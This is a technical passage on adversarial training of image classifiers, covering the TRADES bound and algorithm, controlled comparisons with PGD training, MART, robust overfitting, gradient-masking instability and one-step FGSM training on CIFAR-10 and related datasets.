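Neither error can serve directly as a training loss. Each counts mistakes, and a count stays flat under small changes to the weights except where a prediction flips. Zhang and colleagues therefore bound both with a smoother loss. They work with two classes, a label Y of +1 or −1, and a network that outputs a score f(X) whose sign is the prediction. A surrogate loss φ, such as the hinge loss max(1 − u, 0), takes the product u = f(X)Y, which is positive when the prediction is right. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

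R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E[ max φ( f(X′) f(X) / λ ) ]

Here R_rob(f) is the robust error and R\*_nat is the lowest clean error any classifier could reach. R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and R\*_φ is its lowest possible value. The maximum is over all X′ within the budget of X, and λ is any positive number. The function ψ depends on φ and converts between excess loss and excess error.

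The proof treats the two parts of robust error separately. For the clean part, it uses an earlier result by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which shows that a small excess loss guarantees a small excess error if φ is "classification-calibrated", roughly meaning that minimising it leads to the best classifier. For the boundary part, Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the clean prediction is correct, which can only increase the error. This leaves the share of inputs for which some X′ gets a different class from X. For those inputs, f(X′)f(X) is zero or negative, so φ is at least 1 and the loss is at least as large as this share.

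Dropping that condition removes the label from the search. It also makes the bound penalize a misclassified input if a small change would correct the prediction, even though such a change does not increase the robust error.

Theorem 3.2 shows that the bound in Theorem 3.1 is tight in the worst case. For any gap θ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the left side equals θ and the surrogate loss is arbitrarily close to the lowest value that Theorem 3.1 permits. So nobody can improve the bound for all distributions and classifiers at once. The proof uses an unusual case in which the data consist of two points and the classifier gives both the same class. As λ shrinks, the second term of the bound vanishes. The construction therefore shows that the clean-error part can't be improved, but it hardly tests the new robustness term.

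Zhang and colleagues also measured both sides of the bound, at a budget of 0.1, for a network that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 3s. The sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. The robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the error.

PGD training also minimises an upper bound on robust error, because its worst-case surrogate loss is at least as large as the number of mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that this bound may be loose in complex problems, but neither theorem compares the two bounds.

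### The TRADES algorithm

For more than two classes, the method replaces the surrogate with the cross-entropy or KL divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, give the form in common use. With p(x) for the probabilities that the network predicts on x, it is

min over θ of E[ −log p_y(x) + β · max KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) ]

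where the maximum runs over all x′ within the budget of x. The first term lowers clean error, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from the images. Raising β makes the network more robust and less accurate on clean images, and in the instructions for their code Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest values between 1 and 10. One update runs as follows:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
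    p ← predicted probabilities on x
    x' ← x + 0.001 · Gaussian noise
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of KL(p ‖ prediction on x') with respect to x'
        x' ← x' + α · sign(g)
        clip x' to within ε of x and to valid pixel values
    loss ← cross-entropy(prediction on x, y)
           + β · KL(prediction on x ‖ prediction on x')
    h ← gradient of loss with respect to θ
    θ ← θ − η · h
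```

The network first computes probabilities for the clean images, and these stay fixed during the search. The search starts very close to each clean image and takes K gradient-sign steps, clipped as in PGD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used ten steps of size 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, close to 8/255. Ten steps can change a pixel by up to 0.07, slightly more than the 0.062 between the two ends of its allowed range.

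In the weight update, both predictions depend on the weights again. The clean image therefore contributes to both terms of the loss, and the penalty can bring the predictions together by changing either one.

The algorithm differs from Theorem 3.1 in several ways. First, the proof covers two classes, while CIFAR-10 has ten. Second, Zhang and colleagues omit ψ⁻¹ "for simplicity of implementation" and rely on tuning the penalty weight β to compensate. The omission has no effect with the hinge loss, where ψ⁻¹ is the identity. With the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, ψ⁻¹ behaves like a square root near zero. An excess loss of 0.01 in base-2 logarithms then allows an excess error of up to about 12 percentage points, and no fixed β can reproduce this square-root relationship. Third, λ is inside φ in the theorem but divides the whole penalty in the algorithm, where β = 1/λ.

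The change of loss also affects which examples the search finds. With two classes, φ(f(X′)f(X)/λ) is largest where the score moves furthest against the clean prediction, so the theorem's search always moves toward the decision boundary. KL divergence also grows when the network becomes more confident in its clean prediction, so the algorithm's search can move away from the boundary.

### Why the search cannot start at the clean image

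PGD can start its search at the clean image when it maximizes the cross-entropy loss against the true label, because that loss normally has a nonzero gradient there. When it maximizes the divergence instead, the two predictions are identical at x′ = x, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, so a search that started there would never move.

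The Gaussian noise in the algorithm solves this by moving the starting point slightly off the clean image, where the gradient is tiny but nonzero. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, which is about a quarter of one brightness level on the 0–255 scale and about a thirtieth of the budget. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the first step is as long as any other.

The noise still influences where the search ends. In a network with two classes, the prediction can be described by one number, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the other. The divergence is lowest at the clean prediction and increases as this number moves up or down from there. Gradient ascent therefore tends to keep moving the number in whichever direction the noise first moved it, even if the other direction leads to a higher divergence. With ten classes, the prediction can move in more directions,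 so the outcome is less like a coin toss, but the search can still settle on the lower of two peaks.

### Cross-entropy, KL and the order of the arguments

Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as a general loss L(f(X), f(X′)) and choose cross-entropy in their experiments. Most later work writes KL divergence. The two are closely related:

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + KL(p‖q)

where the entropy, −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how spread out the clean prediction is. During the search the clean prediction is fixed, so the entropy is a constant. Both forms have the same gradient with respect to the image, and the attack is identical.

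The cross-entropy and KL forms have different weight gradients, because changing the weights changes the clean prediction and its entropy. Minimising the cross-entropy form also minimises β times that entropy, which makes the network more confident in its existing predictions. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.3, and no allowed change to the input affects its prediction. The clean loss pushes the true class's logit up relative to the other with a strength of 0.7. With β = 6, the entropy term pushes it down with a strength of about 1.07, so the update makes a wrong prediction worse. In the KL form, the penalty is zero and only the clean loss affects the update. If the clean prediction were treated as a constant in the update, as it is in virtual adversarial training, the two forms would have the same weight gradient as well.

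The order of the arguments needs checking because KL divergence is not symmetric, and Zhang and colleagues note that one may swap the two predictions. Two public versions of the TRADES attack, one in the attack library Torchattacks and one in the PyTorch forum thread *Different behavior of auto grad on PyTorch1.0 and >=1.1*, compute KL(clean‖altered), as in the formula above. Both pass the log-probabilities on the altered image first and the clean probabilities second. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss* treats its second argument as the target and computes target · log(target/input).

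### When the two searches disagree

Searching for the largest loss and searching for the largest divergence can give very different results, as two examples with two classes show. In the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image, and allowed changes can move this anywhere from 0.6 to 0.999. In the second, the clean probability is 0.3, so the network is wrong, and the range is 0.1 to 0.8. In both examples, the largest loss and the largest divergence are at opposite ends of the range.

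| Clean probability | Altered probability | Loss against the true label | KL(clean‖altered) | KL(altered‖clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.226 | 0.311 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.583 | 0.534 |

In the first example, the worst case is the input where the correct class's probability falls to 0.6, but the most-divergent input is the one where it rises to 0.999. This is because the divergence depends on ratios between probabilities. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 cuts the other class's probability by a factor of 100, from 0.1 to 0.001, while going from 0.9 to 0.6 only multiplies it by four. Training on the most-divergent input discourages the extra confidence and does nothing about the drop to 0.6.

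This first kind of disagreement is probably uncommon. It occurs only if the upper end is above about 0.996; at 0.99 the divergence is only 0.144, and the search would choose 0.6 instead. The attack must also be able to raise the difference between the logits by 4.7 but lower it by only 1.8. If the attack can move it equally far both ways, the divergence is always larger on the side nearer to 50%, which is also the worst case for an image that the network classifies correctly. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence would remove the problem in this example too, as the last column shows.

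In the second example, the worst case is 0.1, but the most-divergent example is the one at 0.8, which the network classifies correctly. An equal range in both directions doesn't help here, because moving toward 50% now means moving toward the correct answer. Swapping the divergence's arguments doesn't help either. When a two-class network misclassifies an image, the search will typically choose a change that corrects the mistake.

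The penalty then resists a move toward the right answer, pushing down the difference between the logits on the altered image with a strength of 0.50β. Because the clean prediction can also move, the penalty pushes the same difference up on the clean image with a strength of 0.47β. If the weights change both images' logits together, these two pushes nearly cancel, and most of the clean loss's upward push of 0.7 survives. The network can then still learn the right label from this image, but the update doesn't use the neighbour at 0.1. PGD training would have used it, pushing its logits in the right direction with a strength of 0.9.

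Misclassified images aren't rare during adversarial training. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that a small CIFAR-10 network still misclassified 13% of its clean training images after training with ten-step PGD.

### Worst-case examples with a consistency penalty

The penalty on changed predictions can also be used with worst-case examples. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow did this in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), a year before TRADES. Their attack maximises the loss against a label, as in PGD training. The weight update then lowers the loss on both the clean and the adversarial image, plus a multiple of the squared distance between their logits. They reported the best results until then against the PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out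 that the method departs from the min-max formulation by also training on clean images and including targeted attacks.

TRADES, by contrast, ignores the label when searching for examples, and its penalty compares probabilities instead of logits. Zhang and colleagues stress that their theory requires a calibrated loss for this comparison, and that the squared distance between logits is not calibrated.

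Logit pairing may work mainly by keeping all logits small, rather than by making them match. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 6 on a clean cat picture and 2 on its adversarial example. The network can close the gap by raising the 2 or lowering the 6. The ordinary loss on the adversarial image already raises the 2, so *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that the main effect of pairing is to lower the 6. A variant in the original logit pairing paper supports this explanation, since it paired the logits of random clean images, which could show different classes, and still gave a competitive defence. However, small logits alone don't remove adversarial examples, because dividing every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change any predictions.

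Wang and colleagues revisited worst-case examples, focusing on misclassified images. They took the 13% of training images that their first network got wrong and an equally large set that it got right. They then retrained the network, treating one of the sets differently, and measured test accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

- Leaving the misclassified images unattacked caused a drastic fall in robustness. Leaving the correctly classified ones unattacked caused only a slight fall.
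- Attacking the misclassified images with FGSM instead of ten-step PGD made almost no difference. Doing this to the correctly classified images reduced robustness.
- Adding a KL penalty on the misclassified images raised robustness significantly. The same penalty on the correctly classified images helped less.

These results suggest that, on misclassified images, a precise search matters little but the loss used in the weight update matters a great deal. They don't show that the TRADES search works well on those images, because none of the variations trained on a change that corrected the mistake. Both FGSM and PGD moved images away from their true labels, and the KL penalty compared each clean image with its PGD example.

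The method that Wang and colleagues built on these findings, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), finds x′ with ordinary PGD and minimises

BCE( p(x′), y ) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) · ( 1 − p_y(x) )

λ multiplies the penalty, as β does in TRADES. BCE is boosted cross-entropy, which adds a second term to the usual loss, giving: −log p_y(x′) − log(1 − the highest probability of any wrong class). The factor 1 − p_y(x) gives the penalty more weight when the network assigns the true class a low probability on the clean image. Because this factor changes smoothly, training doesn't have to strictly divide images into correctly and incorrectly classified ones.

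In both examples above, MART would train on the altered image with the highest loss. In the second example, that is the image at 0.1, which has a boosted loss of 4.61 and a penalty of 0.154 · 0.7, or 0.108, before multiplying by λ. In the first, it is the image at 0.6, which has a boosted loss of 1.02 and a penalty of 0.226 · 0.1, or 0.023. The penalty is almost five times as large on the misclassified image, although the divergence is smaller.

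Other methods keep the basic form of TRADES but change its penalty. *HAT*, by Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, adds a second penalty based on extra "helper" samples, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness*. That paper's own method puts more of the TRADES penalty on less robust images, with weights derived from a new upper bound on boundary error. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* changes the divergence by adding information about each class as a whole, so that the penalty depends less on the prediction for a single image. This could help when the clean prediction is wrong, since TRADES otherwise uses that prediction as its only reference point.

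## How the two kinds of example compare in experiments

The first comparison on CIFAR-10 strongly favoured TRADES. Zhang and colleagues used it to train a WRN-34-10, a residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width. They then ran twenty-step PGD at a budget of 0.031 against this network and the one that Mądry and colleagues had released. The last column shows boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

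| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.30% | 47.04% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 28.31% |

With β = 6, TRADES had 9.6 percentage points higher robust accuracy than PGD training and 2.4 points lower clean accuracy. With β = 1, it was slightly better on both. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps reduced the β = 6 network's robust accuracy only to 56.43%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, robust accuracy was almost the same for the two methods, at 96.07% for TRADES and 96.01% for PGD training.

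Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks that craft examples on a substitute network. Against examples crafted on an ordinarily trained network, a TRADES-trained network kept 87.60% accuracy and a PGD-trained network kept 84.39%. The 3.2-point lead nearly matches the difference in their clean accuracies (88.64% and 85.49%), so it is little evidence of greater robustness. When each network was tested on examples crafted on the other, TRADES led by 4.1 points.

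### How β trades accuracy for robustness

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the penalty weight β by training a smaller network, ResNet-18, with ten different values. The table shows seven of them.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.85% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
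| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

Clean error rises and boundary error falls with each increase in β in the table, as the decomposition behind TRADES predicts. But the gain in robust accuracy per point of clean accuracy lost shrinks steadily. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 11 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by less than two points, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and lowers clean accuracy by two. On MNIST, with an easier perturbation budget of 0.1, increasing β over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

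### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Most of the 9.6-point gap on CIFAR-10 disappears if PGD training stops at the right time. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' training and measured test accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout. This accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end. They named this decline, which happened while robustness on the training images kept rising, robust overfitting.

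TRADES has the same problem. When Rice and colleagues ran its public code to completion, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%. The published TRADES network came from near the peak, because the code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares these settings with those of Mądry and colleagues, who trained for 200 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150, and did not stop early. The original comparison was therefore between a TRADES network near its peak robust accuracy and a Mądry network trained well past its own peak.

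With early stopping, PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy under the attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues describe the two networks as having the same architecture, although the papers give its depth as 28 and 34 layers. They chose the stopping point using test accuracy, which can inflate the result. In a separate test on a ResNet-18, however, they chose it using 1,000 held-out training images, and accuracy was only 0.2 points lower.

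Robust overfitting occurs on other datasets too. Between the peak and the end of training, PGD-trained networks lost 6.6 points of robust accuracy on SVHN, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but didn't prevent it, and they lowered the peak. Rice and colleagues also tried penalizing large weights, masking a patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. When training ran to the end, none of these worked as well as stopping early.

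The cause of this decline is less clear. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to the labels. Some images lie close to a class boundary, and their adversarial versions are ambiguous, but the training loss still pushes the network to assign 100% probability to the original class. A network that memorises these labels becomes overconfident around such images. Penalising overconfident predictions removed much of the decline for several training methods, which supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

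### Weight decay and other settings

Early stopping was one of many differences between published experiments. Pang and colleagues listed the settings behind 21 CIFAR-10 papers and found three different values of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update. They trained networks with PGD training and with TRADES, and from each run kept the epoch with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD. In the results below, the budget is 8/255 and batch normalisation is handled the same way for both methods. WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as WRN-34-10.

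| Network | Weight decay | PGD training: clean | PGD training: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 84.50% | 50.94% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 84.04% | 53.83% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 49.03% | 84.50% | 51.18% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 53.26% | 85.87% | 54.22% |

TRADES beats PGD training in every row, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Changing the weight decay matters more, adding roughly three to four points to either method while hardly changing clean accuracy for most of the networks. PGD training with the better weight decay value beats TRADES with the worse value, which both original papers used.

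Several other settings can change results as much as the choice of method does. On a ResNet-18, switching from the usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, to Adam lowered PGD training's AutoAttack accuracy from 48.51% to 44.04%. Quadrupling the batch size without adjusting the learning rate lowered a WRN-34-10's accuracy under ten-step PGD by more than six points. The statistics used for batch normalisation during the attack mainly affect clean accuracy. The code of Mądry and colleagues uses averages from the current batch, while the TRADES code uses stored averages from earlier batches. With weight decay at 0.0005 on the WRN-34-10, the stored averages raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points for PGD training and 1.4 for TRADES, and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.3 points. If the two public implementations are compared unmodified, some of TRADES's clean accuracy therefore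 comes from the stored averages rather than its loss.

Together, such settings have greatly changed the results of PGD training without changing its objective. The network from Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a wider PGD-trained network that Rice and colleagues released, trained with early stopping and the larger weight decay, has 53.42%.

### Separating the search from the training loss

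Comparing TRADES with PGD training changes both the example the attack searches for and the loss the network trains on. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) varied these separately in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with ten attack steps, a weight decay of 0.0005 and early stopping on held-out images. The attack maximised the cross-entropy loss, the KL divergence or the margin loss. The weight update used either the cross-entropy loss on the altered image, as in PGD training, or the TRADES loss.

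For evaluation, they combined AutoAttack's two PGD variants with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. The combination is about as strong as AutoAttack, giving 53.38% on the network from Rice and colleagues compared with AutoAttack's 53.42%. The last two columns are for networks trained on 500,000 additional images.

| Attack maximises | Weight update | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
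|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| KL divergence | Cross-entropy | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| Margin | Cross-entropy | 85.12% | 48.79% | 90.01% | 55.18% |
| Cross-entropy | TRADES | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| KL divergence | TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| Margin | TRADES | 81.60% | 51.28% | 86.88% | 57.82% |

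The first row is PGD training and the fifth is TRADES, whose robust accuracy is 1.1 points higher without the extra images and 1.0 points higher with them. The TRADES loss accounts for this lead. With the same kind of search, using that loss in the weight update always raised robust accuracy, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Searching for the most-divergent example instead of the worst case lowered robust accuracy in three of four comparisons and raised it by only 0.5 points in the fourth, TRADES with extra images. Ten repetitions of PGD training varied by about 0.23 points, and the other figures each come from the better of two runs, so differences of about half a point are weak evidence.

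The second row fits the earlier analysis of misclassified images. For these images, the network often classifies the most-divergent example correctly, which makes it an easy example to train on with the true label. Across the whole dataset, this should act like training against a weaker attack, which is consistent with the 3.4-point rise in clean accuracy and the 2.3-point fall in robust accuracy. The TRADES update is affected less, probably because its clean loss always uses the true label.

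In *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) say this second combination was missing from earlier work and add it as KL-PGD, although Gowal and colleagues had already tested it. Their benchmark, PRBench, covers 222 models on seven datasets. It also measures probabilistic robustness, the chance that a prediction stays correct when the input is changed at random instead of by an attacker. In most cases adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, but those methods kept higher clean accuracy.

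The margin loss gives a much stronger attack on finished networks than cross-entropy, but it worked poorly as the search objective during training. In the third row, robust accuracy was 54.72% under forty-step PGD on the margin loss but 48.79% under the full set of attacks. The network had partly learned to mask its gradients. This is a reason for caution about Robey and colleagues' proposal to train on margin-based attacks, although they run a separate search for each wrong class, while Gowal and colleagues ran one search per image.

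#### Why Rice and Gowal disagree

Gowal and colleagues present their result as contradicting Rice and colleagues, who had found that early-stopped PGD training does as well as TRADES. Much of the disagreement comes from the attack used for evaluation. In the experiment without extra images, the two methods tied under forty-step PGD, at 53.87% for PGD training and 53.85% for TRADES, and TRADES led only under the stronger attacks. The WRN-34-20 networks from Pang and colleagues show the same pattern at the better weight decay. PGD training was ahead by 0.2 points under ten-step PGD and behind by 1.0 under AutoAttack. Rice and colleagues compared the methods using only PGD, so they could easily have missed a difference of this size.

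The remaining one-point advantage may not make TRADES the better method at a given clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also ran PGD training with a perturbation budget 20% larger than the one used for testing. Its robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, with clean accuracy of 83.60%, compared with 51.91% and 82.74% for TRADES. Much of the advantage of TRADES without extra data therefore seems to come from a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which PGD training can also reach with a larger budget. With extra images, the larger budget closed only about a third of the gap.

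MART adds a weighted KL penalty to training on worst-case examples. Without extra images it matched TRADES at 51.93%, but with extra images it fell slightly behind PGD training. It also tended to mask gradients. One large MART network scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

### Training on random labels

PGD training and TRADES perform similarly on ordinary data, but they differ surprisingly when the labels are random. Dong and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one. A network can fit such labels only by memorising each image, and adversarial training requires it to memorise the whole region around each image as well. TRADES reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images, clean and attacked, while PGD training made no progress. Changing the architecture, the number of attack steps, the optimiser or the budget did not help.

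The clean loss in TRADES explains the difference. For about the first 25 epochs, accuracy on clean training images rose while accuracy on attacked ones did not. The gradient of the KL penalty was small then, so the network memorised the images first and later extended each image's label to the region around it. PGD training has to do both from the start, and its gradients are less stable.

Dong and colleagues bound this instability. Write J for the worst-case loss on an image, L for the clean loss, and θ₁ and θ₂ for two nearby settings of the weights. Suppose that moving the input by some distance changes the weight gradient by at most K times that distance. Then

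‖∇J(θ₁) − ∇J(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

The extra term arises because the two weight settings can have different worst-case examples. Each example lies within ε of the clean image, so its gradient can differ from the clean one by up to εK, and the two differences can point in opposite directions. Even a tiny weight update can therefore change the gradient noticeably if it leads the attack to a very different example within the budget. The upper bound only allows for such changes, but in measurements near the starting weights, the gradient of PGD training did change abruptly, while those of the clean loss and TRADES changed smoothly.

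A further experiment links the result to the training loss rather than the kind of example. Dong and colleagues kept the worst-case examples of PGD training but began with the clean loss alone, then gradually shifted the weight to the loss on attacked images. With this change, training on random labels succeeded. Gowal and colleagues likewise found that the loss in the weight update mattered more than the search. Fitting random labels is not useful in itself, but the result suggests that TRADES makes the early part of training easier when the data are hard to fit.

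### When TRADES overstates its robustness

The KL penalty can also produce models that look more robust than they are. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with β = 3 and changed only the random seed. Some runs were normal, but others appeared more robust under PGD and had about half the robustness under AutoAttack, as in these two examples.

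| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The gradient-free Square Attack lowered the unstable network's accuracy far more than PGD did, which suggests gradient masking. A researcher choosing networks by PGD accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. On CIFAR-100 with a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten depended heavily on β and the batch size:

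| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower learning rates helped at β = 3 but not at β = 1. Instability was also more common on datasets with more classes. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, none of six runs on CIFAR-10 was unstable, compared with seven of ten on CIFAR-100 and all three on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Most of these experiments kept the learning rate constant instead of cutting it during training, as is usual. With the usual cuts, none of three runs on CIFAR-100 was unstable at β = 3, but all three were at β = 1, with an average AutoAttack accuracy of 4.82%.

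Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on the divergence, which the attack is designed to increase and the weight update to reduce. The update can reduce it by making predictions truly stable, or by making the loss surface so rugged that the gradient search fails. In unstable runs, the gradient of the KL penalty spiked in certain batches, while that of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. Accuracy was sometimes even higher on the attacked training images than on the clean ones, which means the attack was helping the network classify them.

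They detect the problem with a quantity called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. It is the amount the loss could still rise if its slope at the point where the attack stopped continued to the edge of the budget. A high value means the attack has not converged. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a loss of 6δ − δ² and a budget of 8, the slope at δ = 2 is 2 and the edge is 6 away, so the FOSC is 12. At the peak, δ = 3, the slope is zero, so the FOSC is also zero.

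Some unstable runs recovered on their own after a sudden large weight update, and the remedy imitates this. If the FOSC exceeds a threshold after an epoch, the method adds Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. The noise increases the loss, and the resulting large updates move the network out of the rugged region. The method also never selects a network whose FOSC is too high. On seeds that had been unstable, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, close to the 20.09% of regular runs.

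Training with the usual β = 6 was nearly always stable in these tests, so the main comparisons on CIFAR-10 are probably reliable. At small β, true robustness may be lower than the table shows, because Zhang and colleagues measured it with PGD alone and used a batch size of 128. Li and colleagues found one unstable run in six on CIFAR-10 at β = 1, even with a batch size of 256.

### Unlabelled images

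Because the TRADES search and penalty don't use labels, they also work on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that more unlabelled images give a better estimate of how often predictions change within the budget.

PGD training needs a label for every image. A common solution is pseudo-labelling, which uses an ordinary classifier to label the images, but some of these labels will be wrong. If the classifier labels a photograph of a deer as a horse, PGD training teaches the network to answer "horse" everywhere within the budget around that photograph. The TRADES penalty only requires the network to give the same answer everywhere within the budget, whatever that answer is. However, a network that gives the same answer for every image satisfies the penalty perfectly, so some labelled images are still needed to teach the classes.

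In practice the difference has been small. Gowal and colleagues used pseudo-labels for both methods, including in the clean loss of TRADES. Adding 500,000 images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41% for PGD training and from 51.91% to 59.45% for TRADES, nearly the same gain. In line with the theory, however, when the weight update used the TRADES loss, the search with labels did better on CIFAR-10 alone, and the label-free search did better once most of the images had pseudo-labels.

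The extra images came from a large collection of tiny web photographs. Gowal and colleagues scored these photographs with a CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the highest-scoring ones for each class. With PGD training, 200,000 of these images gave 57.29% robust accuracy, 500,000 gave 59.12% and a million gave 58.89%. Each additional image scores lower, so a larger set contains more pictures that don't belong to any of the ten classes.

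### Data, network size and the strongest models

The choice between PGD training and TRADES affects robust accuracy much less than adding half a million training images does. The table gives the gains in robust accuracy that Gowal and colleagues measured when they made single changes to PGD training on a WRN-28-10.

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES instead of PGD training | +1.1 | +1.0 |
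| Weight averaging | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Swish instead of ReLU units | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| 70% of each batch from the extra images instead of 50% | n/a | +1.0 |

Swish is a smooth alternative to ReLU. Other smooth units gave no consistent gain. A larger network helped more than any change in the table. A WRN-34-20, which has about five times as many weights, reached 52.91% without extra images, a gain of 2.1 points. Depth helped more than width. A network with 46 layers and 15 times the standard width beat one with 28 layers and 20 times the width by 1.0 points, at about the same training time.

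Their best models combined the TRADES loss, weight averaging, Swish and a network with 70 layers and 267 million weights. AutoAttack accuracy was 57.20% with CIFAR-10 alone, up from the previous record of 53.74%, and 65.88% with the extra images, up from 59.53%. Without the extra images, network size had begun to matter less, since a smaller WRN-34-20 trained with the same methods reached 56.86%.

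Bartoldson and colleagues later took the same approach much further, reaching 74% with the TRADES loss and synthetic images. One limit for Gowal and colleagues was the supply of relevant photographs, whereas a generator can keep producing pictures of the ten classes. Some of the strongest results on CIFAR-10 use the TRADES loss, but its one-point lead in controlled tests suggests that most of the improvement since 2019 came from data, network size and training settings.

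## One-step training from a random start

Adversarial training with FGSM requires two gradients per batch, one for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with eight for PGD training with seven steps. Researchers had largely dismissed the method by 2018 because the networks it produced resisted FGSM but not PGD. Wong and colleagues revived it by starting the attack step at a random point within the perturbation budget instead of at the clean image.

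### Why researchers dismissed FGSM training

In the original version, Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss:

½ · L(θ, x, y) + ½ · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y)

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise instead of the gradient helped little or not at all. The error rate was 86.2% when every pixel of the training images was randomly raised or lowered by ε, and 90.4% when the noise was drawn uniformly from within the budget. These figures only measure resistance to the one-step attack used in training.

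Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training to ImageNet and obtained robustness to single-step attacks. They also found that trained networks could be more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones, an effect they named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the change, so the change contains information about the label, which a network can learn to use. For example, if the attack always brightens one corner of a cat picture, a network that associates a bright corner with "cat" will classify attacked cats correctly, whatever else is in the picture. The loss of such a network rises and then falls within the attack's single step, as in the earlier one-dimensional example where FGSM overshot the peak.

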